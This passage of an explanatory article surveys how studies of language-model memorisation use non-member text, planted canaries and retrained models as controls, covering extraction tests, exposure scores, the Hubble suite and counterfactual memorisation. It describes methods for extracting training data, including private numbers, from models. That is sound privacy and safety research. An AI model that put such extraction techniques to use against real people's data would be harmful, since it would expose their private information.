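# Text from outside the training data as a control in studies of language model memorisation

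## What reproduced text does and does not show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. The finished model sometimes reproduces passages from this data word for word. The *New York Times* based part of its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft on such output. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) reprints an example in which GPT-4 outputs several paragraphs of a *Times* investigation into the New York taxi trade, with only scattered changes. Reproduced text also raises privacy concerns, because developers train on web pages that contain people's names, addresses and phone numbers.

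When a model reproduces a passage, it has often stored it, but it can also produce the right words because they were easy to guess or because the user's request already contained them. To tell these cases apart, researchers run the same procedure on comparable text that the model never saw. Memory cannot explain a success there, so the success rate on unseen text measures how often the procedure succeeds without memory. The unseen text may be random numbers, new Wikipedia entries or a novelist's latest book, and the choice matters a good deal.

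### Memorisation and extraction

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. A model has memorised a passage if it stores information about that specific passage and therefore gives it unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised training text in its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, stress that memorisation happens during training and that the output that appears later is a symptom of it.

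Nobody can list what a model has memorised by reading its weights, so researchers rely on the text they can get out by prompting. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that this approach "inherently underestimates memorization", since better ways of getting text out may exist. They add that a correct output does not show how the model produced it, and that no sharp line separates memorising from generalising. They think generalisation is unlikely to produce long verbatim passages, which is one reason the standard test uses fairly long ones.

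That test follows a definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document and prompts the model with the first 50, the prefix. The model then generates 50 more, which must exactly match the remaining 50, the suffix. In the paper's toy example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model succeeds if it completes the prompt "My phone number is" with the right digits.

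Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. (Carlini and colleagues give 25 words for their own data, which includes a lot of computer code.) The number is a convention with some evidence behind it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured accidental overlap between RedPajama, a very large open training set, and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. However, they measured how often writers produce the same text by chance, and a model given 50 tokens of context can predict the next 50 more easily than a journalist who has never seen the article. The risk of false matches is greater with shorter suffixes. They become much more common at 10 tokens, and researchers are now disputing a study that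 counts runs of five words.

### Generation probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, the decoding scheme, uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one at random. Most of the studies discussed here that use top-k sampling set k to 40.

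The original test used greedy decoding, which can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the output diverged from the suffix. The standard test counts this as a failure, yet every later token in the true suffix ranked first once the correct 37th token was in place. Under top-k sampling, the model produces the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

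That 16.2% is a generation probability: the probability that the model produces a given suffix exactly when given the prompt. It is a product with one factor for each token,

P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct token given the prefix and all the correct suffix tokens before it. Nobody has to sample thousands of outputs to find it. The researcher runs the model once over the true passage, reads off the probability of each token and multiplies.

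The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns every correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole passage is then about 0.5% over 50 tokens and about 0.0027% over 100. The paper counts a passage as extracted only if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token over a 50-token suffix. The Pythia passage averages about 96%.

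A generation probability also determines how many attempts a user would need to get an exact copy. If the probability is p, the chance of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of success takes 17 attempts when p is 16.2% and about 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

A high generation probability over 50 tokens is rare, and Cooper and colleagues say that for training text it almost always means memorisation. The "almost" matters because a passage that counts upwards from 1 would also score very well, even if the model had not memorised it.

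### What else could explain a match

Some language, such as stock phrases and standard legal wording, is predictable enough to leave a competent model few alternatives. One way to measure the effect of this predictability is to test a different model on the same text. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022 with the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. On a sample of Pile passages that deliberately over-represented repeated text, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 40%. GPT-2, a model of similar size that OpenAI had trained on a different set of web pages, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. Most of the 40% therefore still counts as memorisation. The control is slightly imperfect because both training sets came from the internet, and GPT-2 may well have seen some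 of the passages too. The alternative is to test the same model on passages of the same kind that it has not seen.

Repetitive text is the extreme case, and it is common enough to need separate treatment. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified the passages that the Pythia models reproduce exactly (with 32-token prefixes and suffixes). They call a passage recited if the training data contains at least six copies of it, reconstructed if it only repeats a short string or counts upwards, and recollected otherwise. They note that a model could produce a reconstructed passage perfectly without ever having seen it. As the models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the recollected share of reproduced passages rose from 4.5% to 11.3%, while reconstruction hardly increased, which suggests that even the smallest model had learned to continue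 a pattern. Researchers can exclude such passages beforehand, as Nasr and colleagues did by requiring a minimum level of variety in the output, or they can include equally repetitive unseen passages among the controls and see how they score.

Prompt leakage occurs when the prompt supplies some or all of the text that the researcher then counts as extracted. It is a fault in the procedure and has little to do with the passage. The risk is small in the standard test, because the prefix stops where the suffix begins, but it grows when people or a search program write prompts specially for each passage. Researchers can control for leakage by building prompts for unseen passages in exactly the same way. If the method puts the target text into the prompts, it will do so for the unseen passages too.

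In the last explanation, unlike the others, the model did memorise something, but from a different source. A famous speech may appear in the training data thousands of times, in books, web pages and other people's articles. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a model could complete, removed them from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, it completed about 1%. They searched for the origin of a few randomly chosen passages that the new model still completed, and in every case found slightly altered copies that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the passages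 it still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Liu and colleagues distinguish completion from extraction. Completion means that the model supplies the right suffix, whatever the reason, while extraction also requires that the passage was in the training data. Newly written text cannot help trace a completion to its source, because it shows only what a model does with no exposure at all. To find out whether one document made the difference, a researcher has to remove it and retrain, or plant a random string that exists nowhere else.

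### Members, non-members and controls

Liu's altered copies show why "never saw" needs a definition. A near-duplicate of a passage is a copy that differs only slightly from it, say in punctuation or a word or two. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, count near-duplicates as the same text. They fix a passage length, a measure of difference such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance. A passage is a member if the training data contains a stretch of that length that differs from it by no more than the tolerance. Otherwise it is a non-member. A document's contents can therefore be members even if the document was kept out of the training data, because the data may include a lightly edited copy from another website. Candidates are the passages under test, which a researcher knows or suspects to be members.

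Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they rely on dates. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data, so anything written later is usually a non-member. But if a new book quotes an old poem that was in the training data, the control contains training text and is contaminated.

A negative control applies the same test to text the model cannot have memorised, such as passages from outside its training data (non-member passages). Any result that indicates memorisation is therefore a false positive. The test's false-positive rate is the share of non-member passages that produce such a result.

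A useful negative control is matched, meaning that it is non-member text that resembles the candidates in source, format, length and style. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the candidates will look memorised even if they are only easier to predict. For example, a model will fail to continue a string of random tokens that it has never seen, but this is very little evidence of how it would do on an unseen page of a thriller.

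A failed extraction does not show that a passage was absent from the training data. Models do not memorise most of their training data, and Nasr and colleagues estimate that the standard kind of test recovers roughly 1% of it for many models. Even a memorised passage may need a longer prompt. In the 2022 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the sampled passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. A test can also miss a memorised passage because of the decoding scheme, as happened with Pythia, or because it requires an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

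ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) appeared to have memorised almost nothing when tested with attacks that had worked on other models. Nasr and colleagues then found a kind of prompt that made it stop responding conversationally and emit training data at 150 times the earlier rate.

### "Repeat after me"

In an intentionally silly experiment, Cooper and Grimmelmann once asked ChatGPT to repeat a line from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which was very likely in its training data, and then some prose of their own, which was not. It repeated both exactly. The second request served as a matched control, showing that exact repetition alone is not evidence that the model had memorised the *Star Trek* line.

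Cooper and colleagues ran a larger version for *First Principles*. They used OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an instruction-following model whose training data is public, so they could check which passages the data included. They took the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and 3,000 from after the cutoff, then prompted the model to repeat each excerpt word for word and add nothing. They used greedy decoding and counted a repetition only if every character matched.

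| Passages | Repeated exactly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 members | 70.1% | 68.4–71.7% |
| 3,000 non-members | 70.6% | 69.0–72.3% |

The first half of the experiment produced about 2,100 verbatim Wikipedia passages from a model that had certainly trained on them. The second half showed that this number is not evidence of memorisation, because the model was copying from the prompt and did so just as well with text from outside its training data.

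OLMo may still have memorised some of those 2,100 passages, but this procedure cannot identify which, because a successful reproduction looks the same whether or not the passage was memorised. The leak is obvious here because the prompt contains the word "repeat", but the comparison would also have revealed a subtler one, even if nobody knew the mechanism.

### How the first extraction study dealt with it

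In the early study *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defined a string as extractable if some prompt exists for which that string is the model's most likely continuation. They recognised that this would make every string extractable, because the prompt could be "Repeat the following sentence" followed by the string. Tightening the definition did not help much, since a prompt could instead ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. They therefore used only short prompts, either a start marker alone or 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

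With short prompts, the model had little to copy, but it could still produce predictable text. The team generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by perplexity, lowest first. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. It is 1 divided by the typical probability per token, so a probability of 0.9 per token gives a perplexity of about 1.11. Memorised text should rank near the top of such a list, and a good deal of it did, including the full text of a common software licence. But predictable text ranked there too, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and "I love you" repeated many times.

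"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" compares GPT-2's predictions with several other measures of how predictable a sample is. One uses a smaller version of GPT-2, on the theory that a small model has less capacity to memorise rare text but predicts ordinary text nearly as well. Another uses zlib, a standard file-compression program that has no model of English but compresses repetitive text well. A sample that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses poorly is a good candidate for memorised text.

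They then inspected 1,800 highly ranked samples, 100 for each of 18 combinations of sampling method and ranking. They searched for the samples on the web, had OpenAI check them against GPT-2's training data, and confirmed 604 as memorised. When GPT-2 started from the bare marker, 9% of the samples ranked by perplexity alone were memorised, and 3% were with more random sampling. Ranking by comparison with zlib raised those figures to 59% and 46%. With web text as the prompt, the zlib ranking reached 67%, the highest rate in the study.

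The filters worked very well for finding memorised text, but they are less good as a general standard of evidence. Zlib detects repetition but misses text that is predictable for other reasons. The smaller GPT-2 was trained on the same pages as the larger one, so comparing the two also tends to discard passages that both had memorised. The final check establishes only that a string was in the training data. Trivial strings, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, also pass that check, and the team had to weed them out by judgement.

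The definition that Nasr and colleagues gave in 2023 still allows a request to repeat a sentence, because it permits any prompt that an attacker could construct without access to the training data. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose leaving the prompts unrestricted, dropping the special filters, and running the same procedure on matched non-members as controls. Copying and repetition should then raise the scores of the controls along with those of the candidates. For repetitive text, they have checked this only informally, on Llama 3.1 70B, which continued both "I love you I love you" and "green pizza telescope green pizza telescope" with high probability.

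## Planted text: random sequences put in or left out by the experimenter

An experimenter who controls a model's training can make her own unseen text. Suppose she writes 2,000 sentences of the same form, each ending in a different random number, and tosses a coin for each one. She puts the sentence into the training data if the coin lands heads and withholds it otherwise. The inserted sentences can then differ from the withheld ones in age, fame or predictability only by luck, which matters less as the number of sentences grows. If the trained model gives the inserted sentences clearly higher probabilities, it does so because it trained on them.

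Medical researchers assign drugs at random because people who choose to take a drug may differ from those who don't in age, income or health, and nobody can be sure of having adjusted for every difference. Random assignment balances all of these differences on average, including the ones nobody thought of. Choosing at random which sequences to plant likewise means that the experimenter does not have to match the controls to the candidates by topic, style or date.

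Researchers call a planted sequence a canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, made sets of 6,000 canaries. From each set, they randomly chose 3,000 to mix into a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and withheld the rest. They used the combined text to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text). They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary, let it generate the next 10, and subtracted the number of withheld canaries it completed from the number of inserted ones. The subtraction corrects for lucky guesses, which are possible because some of the canaries are in fairly ordinary English.

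### Exposure in *The Secret Sharer*

The method goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), in which Carlini, Liu and colleagues worried that text-prediction models trained on private messages might reveal credit card numbers. They point out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They therefore compare the probability of each planted sequence, or canary, with the probabilities of the other sequences that could have been chosen in its place.

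A canary starts as a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits. There are one billion ways to fill them. The experimenters pick nine digits at random (281265017 in the paper's example) and add the completed sentence to the training data. The other 999,999,999 sentences are the controls. After training, the experimenters compute the probability the model gives each of the billion sentences and sort them from most to least probable. The canary's position in this list is its rank.

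This experiment used a small model that predicted text one character at a time, trained on the Penn Treebank, about 5 megabytes of financial news. The canary ranked first out of a billion sequences. The second, 281265117, differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. The other top-ranked sequences were also slight variations on the canary.

A rank of 1 is more impressive among a billion possibilities than among ten, so the paper converts ranks into a measure called exposure:

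exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank).

For a nine-digit number the first term is log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9.

| Rank | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9 − 19.9 | 10 bits |
| 500,000,000 | 29.9 − 28.9 | 1 bit |

The middle row describes a number that the model has partly memorised. Someone guessing in the order of the model's list would need one million attempts to find it, compared with about 500 million on average for someone guessing blindly.

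Exposure also gives a false-positive rate. It can be written as −log₂ of the share of possible secrets to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as to the canary. A number drawn at random but not inserted would be equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so its exposure would reach 1 bit half of the time and 10 bits about once in 1,000 draws. This holds even if the model is biased towards certain numbers, as this one was towards those starting with 0, because every number is equally likely to be drawn.

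The preference for 0 also meant that greedy decoding would have missed the canary at the first digit. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that follows the most probable partial sequences, and in the same setting it recovered a canary after about 100,000 queries. Over many training runs, the search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the true maximum of 30 because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of the controls, which saves ranking all of them.)

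They also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, so a leak would have been serious. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, inserted between 1 and 10,000 times. The canaries inserted least often showed no sign of memorisation, and even with 10,000 copies exposure reached only 10 bits, far too little for the search program to find them.

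Exposure should fall when training prevents memorisation, and it fell with differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example and adds noise to hide what is left. The small news model had an exposure of 31 after ordinary training. Seven versions trained with differential privacy had exposures between 1.1 and 3.6, close to what a number left out of the training data would get by chance.

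### Hubble: the same idea with prose

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, apply random assignment to text that is closer than random numbers to the kind people worry about and might sue over. Hubble's open models come in pairs. The standard model trains on ordinary web text. The perturbed model trains on the same text in almost the same order, with planted material inserted between documents. The eight models in the core release cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and the two versions.

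The planted material includes 1,000-character passages from popular and obscure Project Gutenberg books, passages from recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. The team randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer levels for smaller collections. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set.

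A passage from a book, unlike a random number, may already be on the web. If so, it can't serve as a non-member, even with zero planted copies. The team therefore searched the web text for matches and deleted 7,540 documents. When removing the matches for a short test question would have meant deleting too much, they dropped the question instead.

Hubble offers two controls. A researcher can compare planted passages with the zero-copy passages in the same model, or give the same passage to the perturbed and the standard model. The team used the zero-copy items to see how well several tests could pick out the planted ones. The simplest test just measures how probable the model finds the text. These are its results on the largest perturbed model, which trained on 500 billion tokens:

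| Copies planted | Obscure books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen planted item scores higher than a randomly chosen withheld one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A passage planted once is almost impossible to tell from one the model never trained on. At 64 copies, the scores of planted and withheld passages hardly overlap. More elaborate tests did somewhat better at 4 and 16 copies but were still close to guessing at one copy.

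The number of copies was random, so the rise down each column has to be an effect of repetition. This would be hard to establish in ordinary training data, because the passages people copy most often are also famous, quotable or formulaic.

Among the paired models, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the same number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, which suggests that memorisation depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the training data. Larger models needed fewer copies. In separate runs with 1-billion-parameter models, planting all the copies in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorisation at the end, while planting them all in the last quarter left more than spreading them throughout. The results also depended on the measure. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained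 on 100 billion tokens gave the text a significantly higher probability, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies.

Comparison with the standard models also shows a weakness in the zero-copy controls. Training on some questions from a test can change how a model does on the others. The perturbed models did worse than the standard ones on unplanted questions from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and slightly better on those from PopQA, a trivia test. A comparison within the perturbed model alone could not have separated this general change from the effect of memorising particular questions. Random digits are less prone to this problem, because knowing one random number does not help in guessing another.

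Other researchers have started to use the suite. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a way to correct test scores inflated by memorised questions. Developers would plant a few test questions at known rates and use them to calibrate a detector of memorisation. They take the correct score from the standard Hubble model. Simple detectors needed only about ten planted examples, and planted Wikipedia passages were often good enough to calibrate a detector for test questions.

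Their simulations also show that the corrected score can still be too high when contamination is not random. If hard questions are more likely to leak into the training data, removing the memorised questions leaves an easier test. In research on making models forget chosen text, *SHRED* (2026) uses Hubble as one of its benchmarks. The standard that successful forgetting should approach is a model that never trained on the text.

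### From planted text to real documents

Random strings are a poor control for prose, and planting them can also mislead an experimenter about how much a model memorises. Mitchell and colleagues compared strings of random tokens with real emails, filled-in templates and text written by a language model at various temperatures (higher temperatures make less probable words more likely to be chosen). Text written at moderate temperatures gave the strongest signal in the completion test. Random tokens also did relatively badly in a test of whether a canary had been in the training data, unless each one appeared 30 times. An auditor who planted only random tokens would have underestimated the risk to more natural text. *The Secret Sharer* recommends estimating the worst case with canaries very unlike the rest of the data, but the most unusual canaries in this experiment did not give the strongest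 signal.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) isolates the role of structure by planting 100 passages from web pages newer than the original training data, along with shuffled versions of the same passages. The shuffled versions keep the vocabulary but lose nearly all of the predictable structure, so a difference between the two sets must come from the order of the tokens.

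Even for a single type of canary, the result depends on the details of training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They planted 64 records, each with an invented name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. When they blanked out the code in the question, so that the model had to learn it, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies. When they left the code visible, median exposure was below 1.2 bits after 64 copies. In that case the model had learned to copy the code from the question, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied that one.

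A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Records that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every record appeared four times, but 13.3 when the number of copies varied between records. Wei and colleagues had found little interference of this kind in Hubble, but they tested whether, for example, planted test questions affected planted book passages. Timing also had a large effect, and its direction depended on whether the weight adjustments shrank during training. Moving eight copies from the start of training to the end raised median exposure from 3.7 to 13.3 when the adjustments stayed the same size, but lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3 when they shrank. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison within one training run, but the size of the effect may be quite different in another run.

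The results of two experiments with Project Gutenberg passages differ even more. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model with standard training reproduced most planted passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures. It scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of two texts matches in the same order, allowing for gaps. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model family, also planted Gutenberg passages up to 128 times, but its models scored only about 0.18, roughly the same as for unrelated Gutenberg text. The results probably differ because Apertus uses Goldfish loss, a training method that skips a small share of the tokens so that the model never learns a passage as an unbroken sequence. In *Positional Fragility*, the same method kept scores below 0.4.

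The biggest practical obstacle is that experimenters must plant the text before or during training, so outsiders cannot use this method to find out what a finished commercial model has memorised. Planting also takes a lot of computing. Hubble used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, even though its largest training set is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. However, one training run can hold many experiments, as in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025).

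Some evidence suggests that results for canaries carry over to real secrets. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, some of whom had sent credit card or social security numbers. Their search program recovered three of the ten such numbers they examined. But those numbers were short and had a known format, so the researchers could list the alternatives and calculate exposure as they had for canaries. A novel has no such list of alternatives. It also appears in the training data in many partial and altered copies, whereas Hubble's passages are short, self-contained and identical in every copy. Nor are the novels on the web selected at random. For a document already in the training data, the nearest equivalent to planting text is to remove the document and retrain the model.

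## Removing a document and training again

A researcher who wants to know whether training on a document affects how a model performs on it can remove the document from the training data, train a second model in the same way and test both models on the document. The document serves as its own control, so the researcher doesn't need to find unseen text that matches it in style, age and fame. Hubble's paired models allow the same comparison for planted text. However, the two models have to be comparable, and the researcher has to decide when a document is really gone from the training data, which has caused most of the trouble.

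### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. They wanted to separate what a model had picked up from a single document from common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France", which it could have learned almost anywhere. The score of a document x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′].

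S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts the document x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The score is the average performance on x among models that trained on it, minus the average among models that did not. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy per token as M. They gave the model the true text up to each point and counted how often its top prediction for the next token was right.

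Some invented numbers show how the score behaves:

| Document | Accuracy, trained with it | Accuracy, trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a local court case | 62% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Page built from a common template | 93% | 90% | 0.03 |
| Garbled table | 12% | 10% | 0.02 |

The template page and the garbled table both score low, for opposite reasons. Models predict the template page well whether or not they were trained on it, and they predict the garbled table poorly even when they were. To tell such cases apart, Zhang and colleagues also add the two accuracies and call the sum the document's simplicity. It is 1.83 for the template page and 0.22 for the table.

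Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document is in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models yield a score for every document. This applies the coin toss used for planted text to existing documents. They chose this design over comparing two models whose training data differ by one document because randomness in training can easily drown out the effect of one document, and because every document would need its own pair of models. They ran the experiment three times, on news articles (a collection called RealNews), general web pages and English Wikipedia, for a total of 1,200 models. To check that 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings, which already agreed closely with 96 models in each group.

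The highest-scoring texts were mostly unusual. In RealNews, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles 0.58. Reports of particular events scored lower, such as an article about a Texas student's suspension, at 0.28. Two notices about new stock options, which a website had produced by filling company names and prices into a template, scored about 0.04. The models were small (112 million parameters) and went through their training data 60 times, far more than large models usually do. The size of the scores is therefore a poor guide to current models, though the order seems plausible for them too.

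About 38,000 of the two million RealNews articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Tests of a model's output show the opposite trend. The score falls because leaving out one copy does not leave out the others. If an article has ten near-duplicates, a random quarter of the data has only about a 6% chance of missing all ten, so nearly all the models "trained without it" have seen a near-duplicate of it.

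Counterfactual memorisation measures what one document contributed to a model, so it is suited to finding out whether deleting a particular blog post would have mattered. But a poem that appears on thousands of websites would score close to zero even if the model could recite all of it, so the measure is unsuitable for finding out whether the model has stored the poem.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how training on one document changes performance on another, which they call counterfactual influence. They looked for effects on articles held out of training and found two that the models had learned from copies or near-copies in the training data. One, about Israeli archaeologists, was identical to a training article whose web address began with "https" instead of "http". Training on that article raised accuracy on the held-out copy by 0.378, exactly as much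 as on the article itself. The other was a slightly different version of an Associated Press story about Pope Benedict. Training on the version in the training data raised accuracy by 0.165 on that version and by 0.121 on the held-out one.

### Two models for scanned documents

Few researchers can afford to train 400 models. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) mostly used two in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*. They studied models that take an image of a page and a question about it, such as what address appears in a letter, and find the answer on the page. They blanked out the answer in the image and asked the question again. A model that still answered correctly might have memorised the answer in training or might have worked it out from the rest of the page.

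The training set, DocVQA, had about 40,000 questions on public industrial documents. Pinto and colleagues drew about 5,400 of the answers at random and inspected them by hand. They removed those that were still visible after the blanking and those that a reader could easily infer, such as the total of a list of amounts, which left 4,654. They then trained a second model of the same design on DocVQA without these examples, as a generalisation baseline. They counted an answer as memorised if the original model gave it and the baseline did not, and attributed it to generalisation if both models gave it.

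They did this for three systems. At its highest image resolution, Donut gave 63 answers that its baseline could not, and Pix2Struct gave about 94. Some were names or ticket numbers that occurred only once in the training set. PaLI-3 is a larger model with much broader earlier training, and its baseline also gave most of the answers that the original gave at high resolution. These shared answers included the meanings of ambiguous acronyms, properties of chemicals and geographical facts. Anyone who tested only the original PaLI-3 would have reported all of them as leaked training data.

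Donut memorised more answers as Pinto and colleagues lowered the resolution of its training images, with the count rising from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756. They suggest that memorising answers helps a model more when it can hardly read the page.

With only two models, an answer can land in the wrong group by chance. Pinto and colleagues checked this by training models on 50 more versions of the data, with each of the 4,654 examples included in 25 of them. Answers that the baseline had also given had low memorisation scores, as they should. The supposedly memorised answers had scores anywhere from 0 to 1, but for most of them, models trained without the example almost never produced the answer. Two models therefore seem good enough for estimating roughly how many answers are memorised, but a bit risky for judging any single answer.

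The baseline is also limited by what PaLI-3 learned before DocVQA. Pinto and colleagues removed the examples from DocVQA, but PaLI-3 had already trained on a vast collection of images and text from the web. If some of the answers were in that collection, the baseline had been trained on them too, and they would be counted as generalisation. This hardly matters for acronyms and chemistry, but for a rarer fact, "generalisation" means only that the model did not need DocVQA to learn it.

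### Passages that survived deletion

Liu and colleagues removed far more text. They trained models of four sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages.

They then deleted these passages and retrained four times, with stricter and stricter filters. The mildest filter removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages. The others removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a deleted passage. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

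| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training text kept (approx.) | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After exact deletion, the new model still completed word for word about 60,000 passages that were no longer in its training data. The share was similar at the other sizes, between 40% and 48%.

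Most of the randomly chosen examples that Liu and colleagues print follow templates. One comes from a site that sells family histories and prints the same questions about every surname. Others are citations of study guides, or pages that give the title of a slide presentation and then repeat it under the words "Presentation transcript". In the slide pages, the prompt contains the title and the suffix mostly repeats it, so a model that has learned the template can complete the suffix from the prompt. The clause that makes the Constitution the supreme law of the United States survived even the 20-token filter.

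Liu and colleagues searched for altered copies of only six of the surviving passages, two for each of the three milder filters, because the search was so resource-intensive. For a passage quoting the Sixth Amendment, they found other quotations of the amendment with different punctuation or a few words missing. For other passages, they found pages built from the same template with a different title.

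The table is better evidence than the six searches that such text explains the completions. Replacing exact deletion with the 20-token filter removed only about another 0.6% of the training text, yet it stopped four fifths of the completions that had survived exact deletion. Losing so little text is very unlikely to have made the model worse at English in general, so the model must have depended on that particular text for those completions.

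The last row is harder to interpret because the 5-token filter removed almost a third of the training data, so the new model differed from the original in much more than the deleted passages. Most of what it could still complete was as trivial as the ten times table. One exception was a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. Given the start of the list, the model finished John Adams's dates and went on to Jefferson and Madison. The filter had removed text that shared even five tokens with this list, so the model had presumably learned the names and dates from pages that presented them differently.

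Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn a text from damaged copies alone. They took three texts of about 1,000 characters that were too new for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. For each text, they made 2,000 altered versions and fine-tuned existing models on them. When they replaced every other token with a random one, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce its target text word for word. Randomly switching between capital and small letters generally worked too. Cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens and padding them with random tokens mostly did not.

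### When seen and unseen text score the same

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that generating a text does not prove that a model memorised it, since a model that can add will give the right sum for numbers it has never seen together.

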